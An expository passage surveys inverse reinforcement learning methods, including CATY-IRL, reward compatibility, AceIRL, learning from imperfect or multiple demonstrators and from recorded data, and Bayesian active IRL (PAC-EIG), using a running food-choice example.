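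The score cannot be used to recover preferences that the expert never shows, because we can infer from the expert's behaviour only that nothing is much better than the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although it ranks the soup far above the cake.

The algorithm CATY-IRL computes these scores in two phases. It first explores the environment without using the expert data. Then, given a reward function, it estimates the best possible total reward from its exploration data and the expert's total reward from recorded demonstrations, and accepts the function if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In a finite environment, scoring all possible reward functions takes on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes. Lazzati and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. CATY-IRL also needs a separate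 supply of demonstrations, but the expert doesn't have to answer questions in states that only the learner visits.

AceIRL uses the expert's answers to focus exploration on plausibly optimal policies. For CATY-IRL's task, no such strategy can substantially reduce the number of exploration episodes in the worst case. But the expert's answers can do little to help with that task. To score a reward that favours soup, the learner has to know how much soup the best policy could get, even if the demonstrations already make that reward implausible. AceIRL doesn't have to score implausible rewards accurately, so focusing its exploration may still reduce the exploration needed on particular problems. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues listed how to analyse such problem-dependent reductions as an open question.

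Lindner and colleagues closed the AceIRL paper by asking whether IRL is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. For reward compatibility, the answer depends on how many rewards the learner must handle. To score a single known reward, CATY-IRL can use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and needs exploration of order H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε². To score all rewards, it needs exploration of order H³SA·(S + log(1/δ))/ε², which for Four Paths with δ = 0.1 is about 19 times as much, ignoring constants. Lazzati and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for reward-free exploration, so in the worst case IRL needs about as much exploration as preparing for any reward revealed later, and it also needs demonstrations.

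### Imperfect experts and recorded data

AceIRL assumes that the expert is optimal and available at every step, and that the learner can explore freely. Later work has relaxed each of these assumptions, though usually not all at once.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a learner that has only recorded data. If the recordings are complete episodes of the expert's behaviour, about H³S²/ε² episodes are enough to cover all rewards. The guarantee then applies to what the expert's policy would earn under the recovered rewards. It does not extend to policies that visit states missing from the recordings, where AceIRL's exploration would be useful.

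Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, extend their score to experts who are not optimal. The user states a range for how far the expert may fall short of the best possible total reward, and a reward is feasible if its score lies in that range. If the muffin eater may be up to 0.01 below the optimum, the reward that swaps muffin and cake becomes feasible. The amount of exploration needed has the same order as for an optimal expert. CATY-OFF-IRL, a version for recorded data, needs no exploration, but it needs more data when some relevant states and actions are covered more thinly.

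Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the feasible set but combine several imperfect demonstrators. The user declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal, and the algorithm keeps only the rewards consistent with all of them. Suppose one person always eats the muffin and another always eats the cake, and each choice is at most 0.05 below the best one. The cake eater's choices rule out the reward that ranks soup far above cake, which the muffin eater's choices alone could not. If the declared shortfalls are too small, however, the algorithm may also exclude the true reward.

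Kim and colleagues prove that the combined feasible set can come close to the one an optimal expert would give, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the demonstrators' behaviour varies enough to rule out the wrong rewards. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method, the type of algorithm Lindner and colleagues used with AceIRL, has a fixed error that the combined set avoids. Their approach outperformed the baselines in experiments on gridworlds and on fine-tuning language models.

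When the feasible set is large, the user still has to choose a reward from it, and AceIRL uses another IRL algorithm for this. Lazzati and Metelli propose using the set's centroid and derive formulas for it. Kim and colleagues build on their work to choose a reward.

Research on choosing what to ask the expert has continued with Bayesian methods. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not assume that the expert is optimal but, unlike AceIRL, assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Its expert chooses better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the value of the action if the expert acts optimally afterwards. The learner knows β, so how often the expert makes each mistake shows how much worse that action is. With β = 2, the expert in the food example would choose the muffin about 50%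 of the time, the cake 49% and the soup 1%, which shows that the cake is almost as good as the muffin and the soup is much worse.

The method, PAC-EIG, maintains a probability distribution over rewards and a current best policy. It requests a demonstration from the starting state expected to reveal the most about where this policy makes serious mistakes. The paper gives the first guarantee of this kind on the learned policy's performance for active IRL with an imperfect expert.

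*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier gridworld study, compared requests for whole demonstrations with requests for single actions. The learner learned more per request from whole demonstrations. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner learned more from that many separately chosen single actions than from one demonstration. The better choice depends on whether the expert's time goes mainly into starting a demonstration or into each action.
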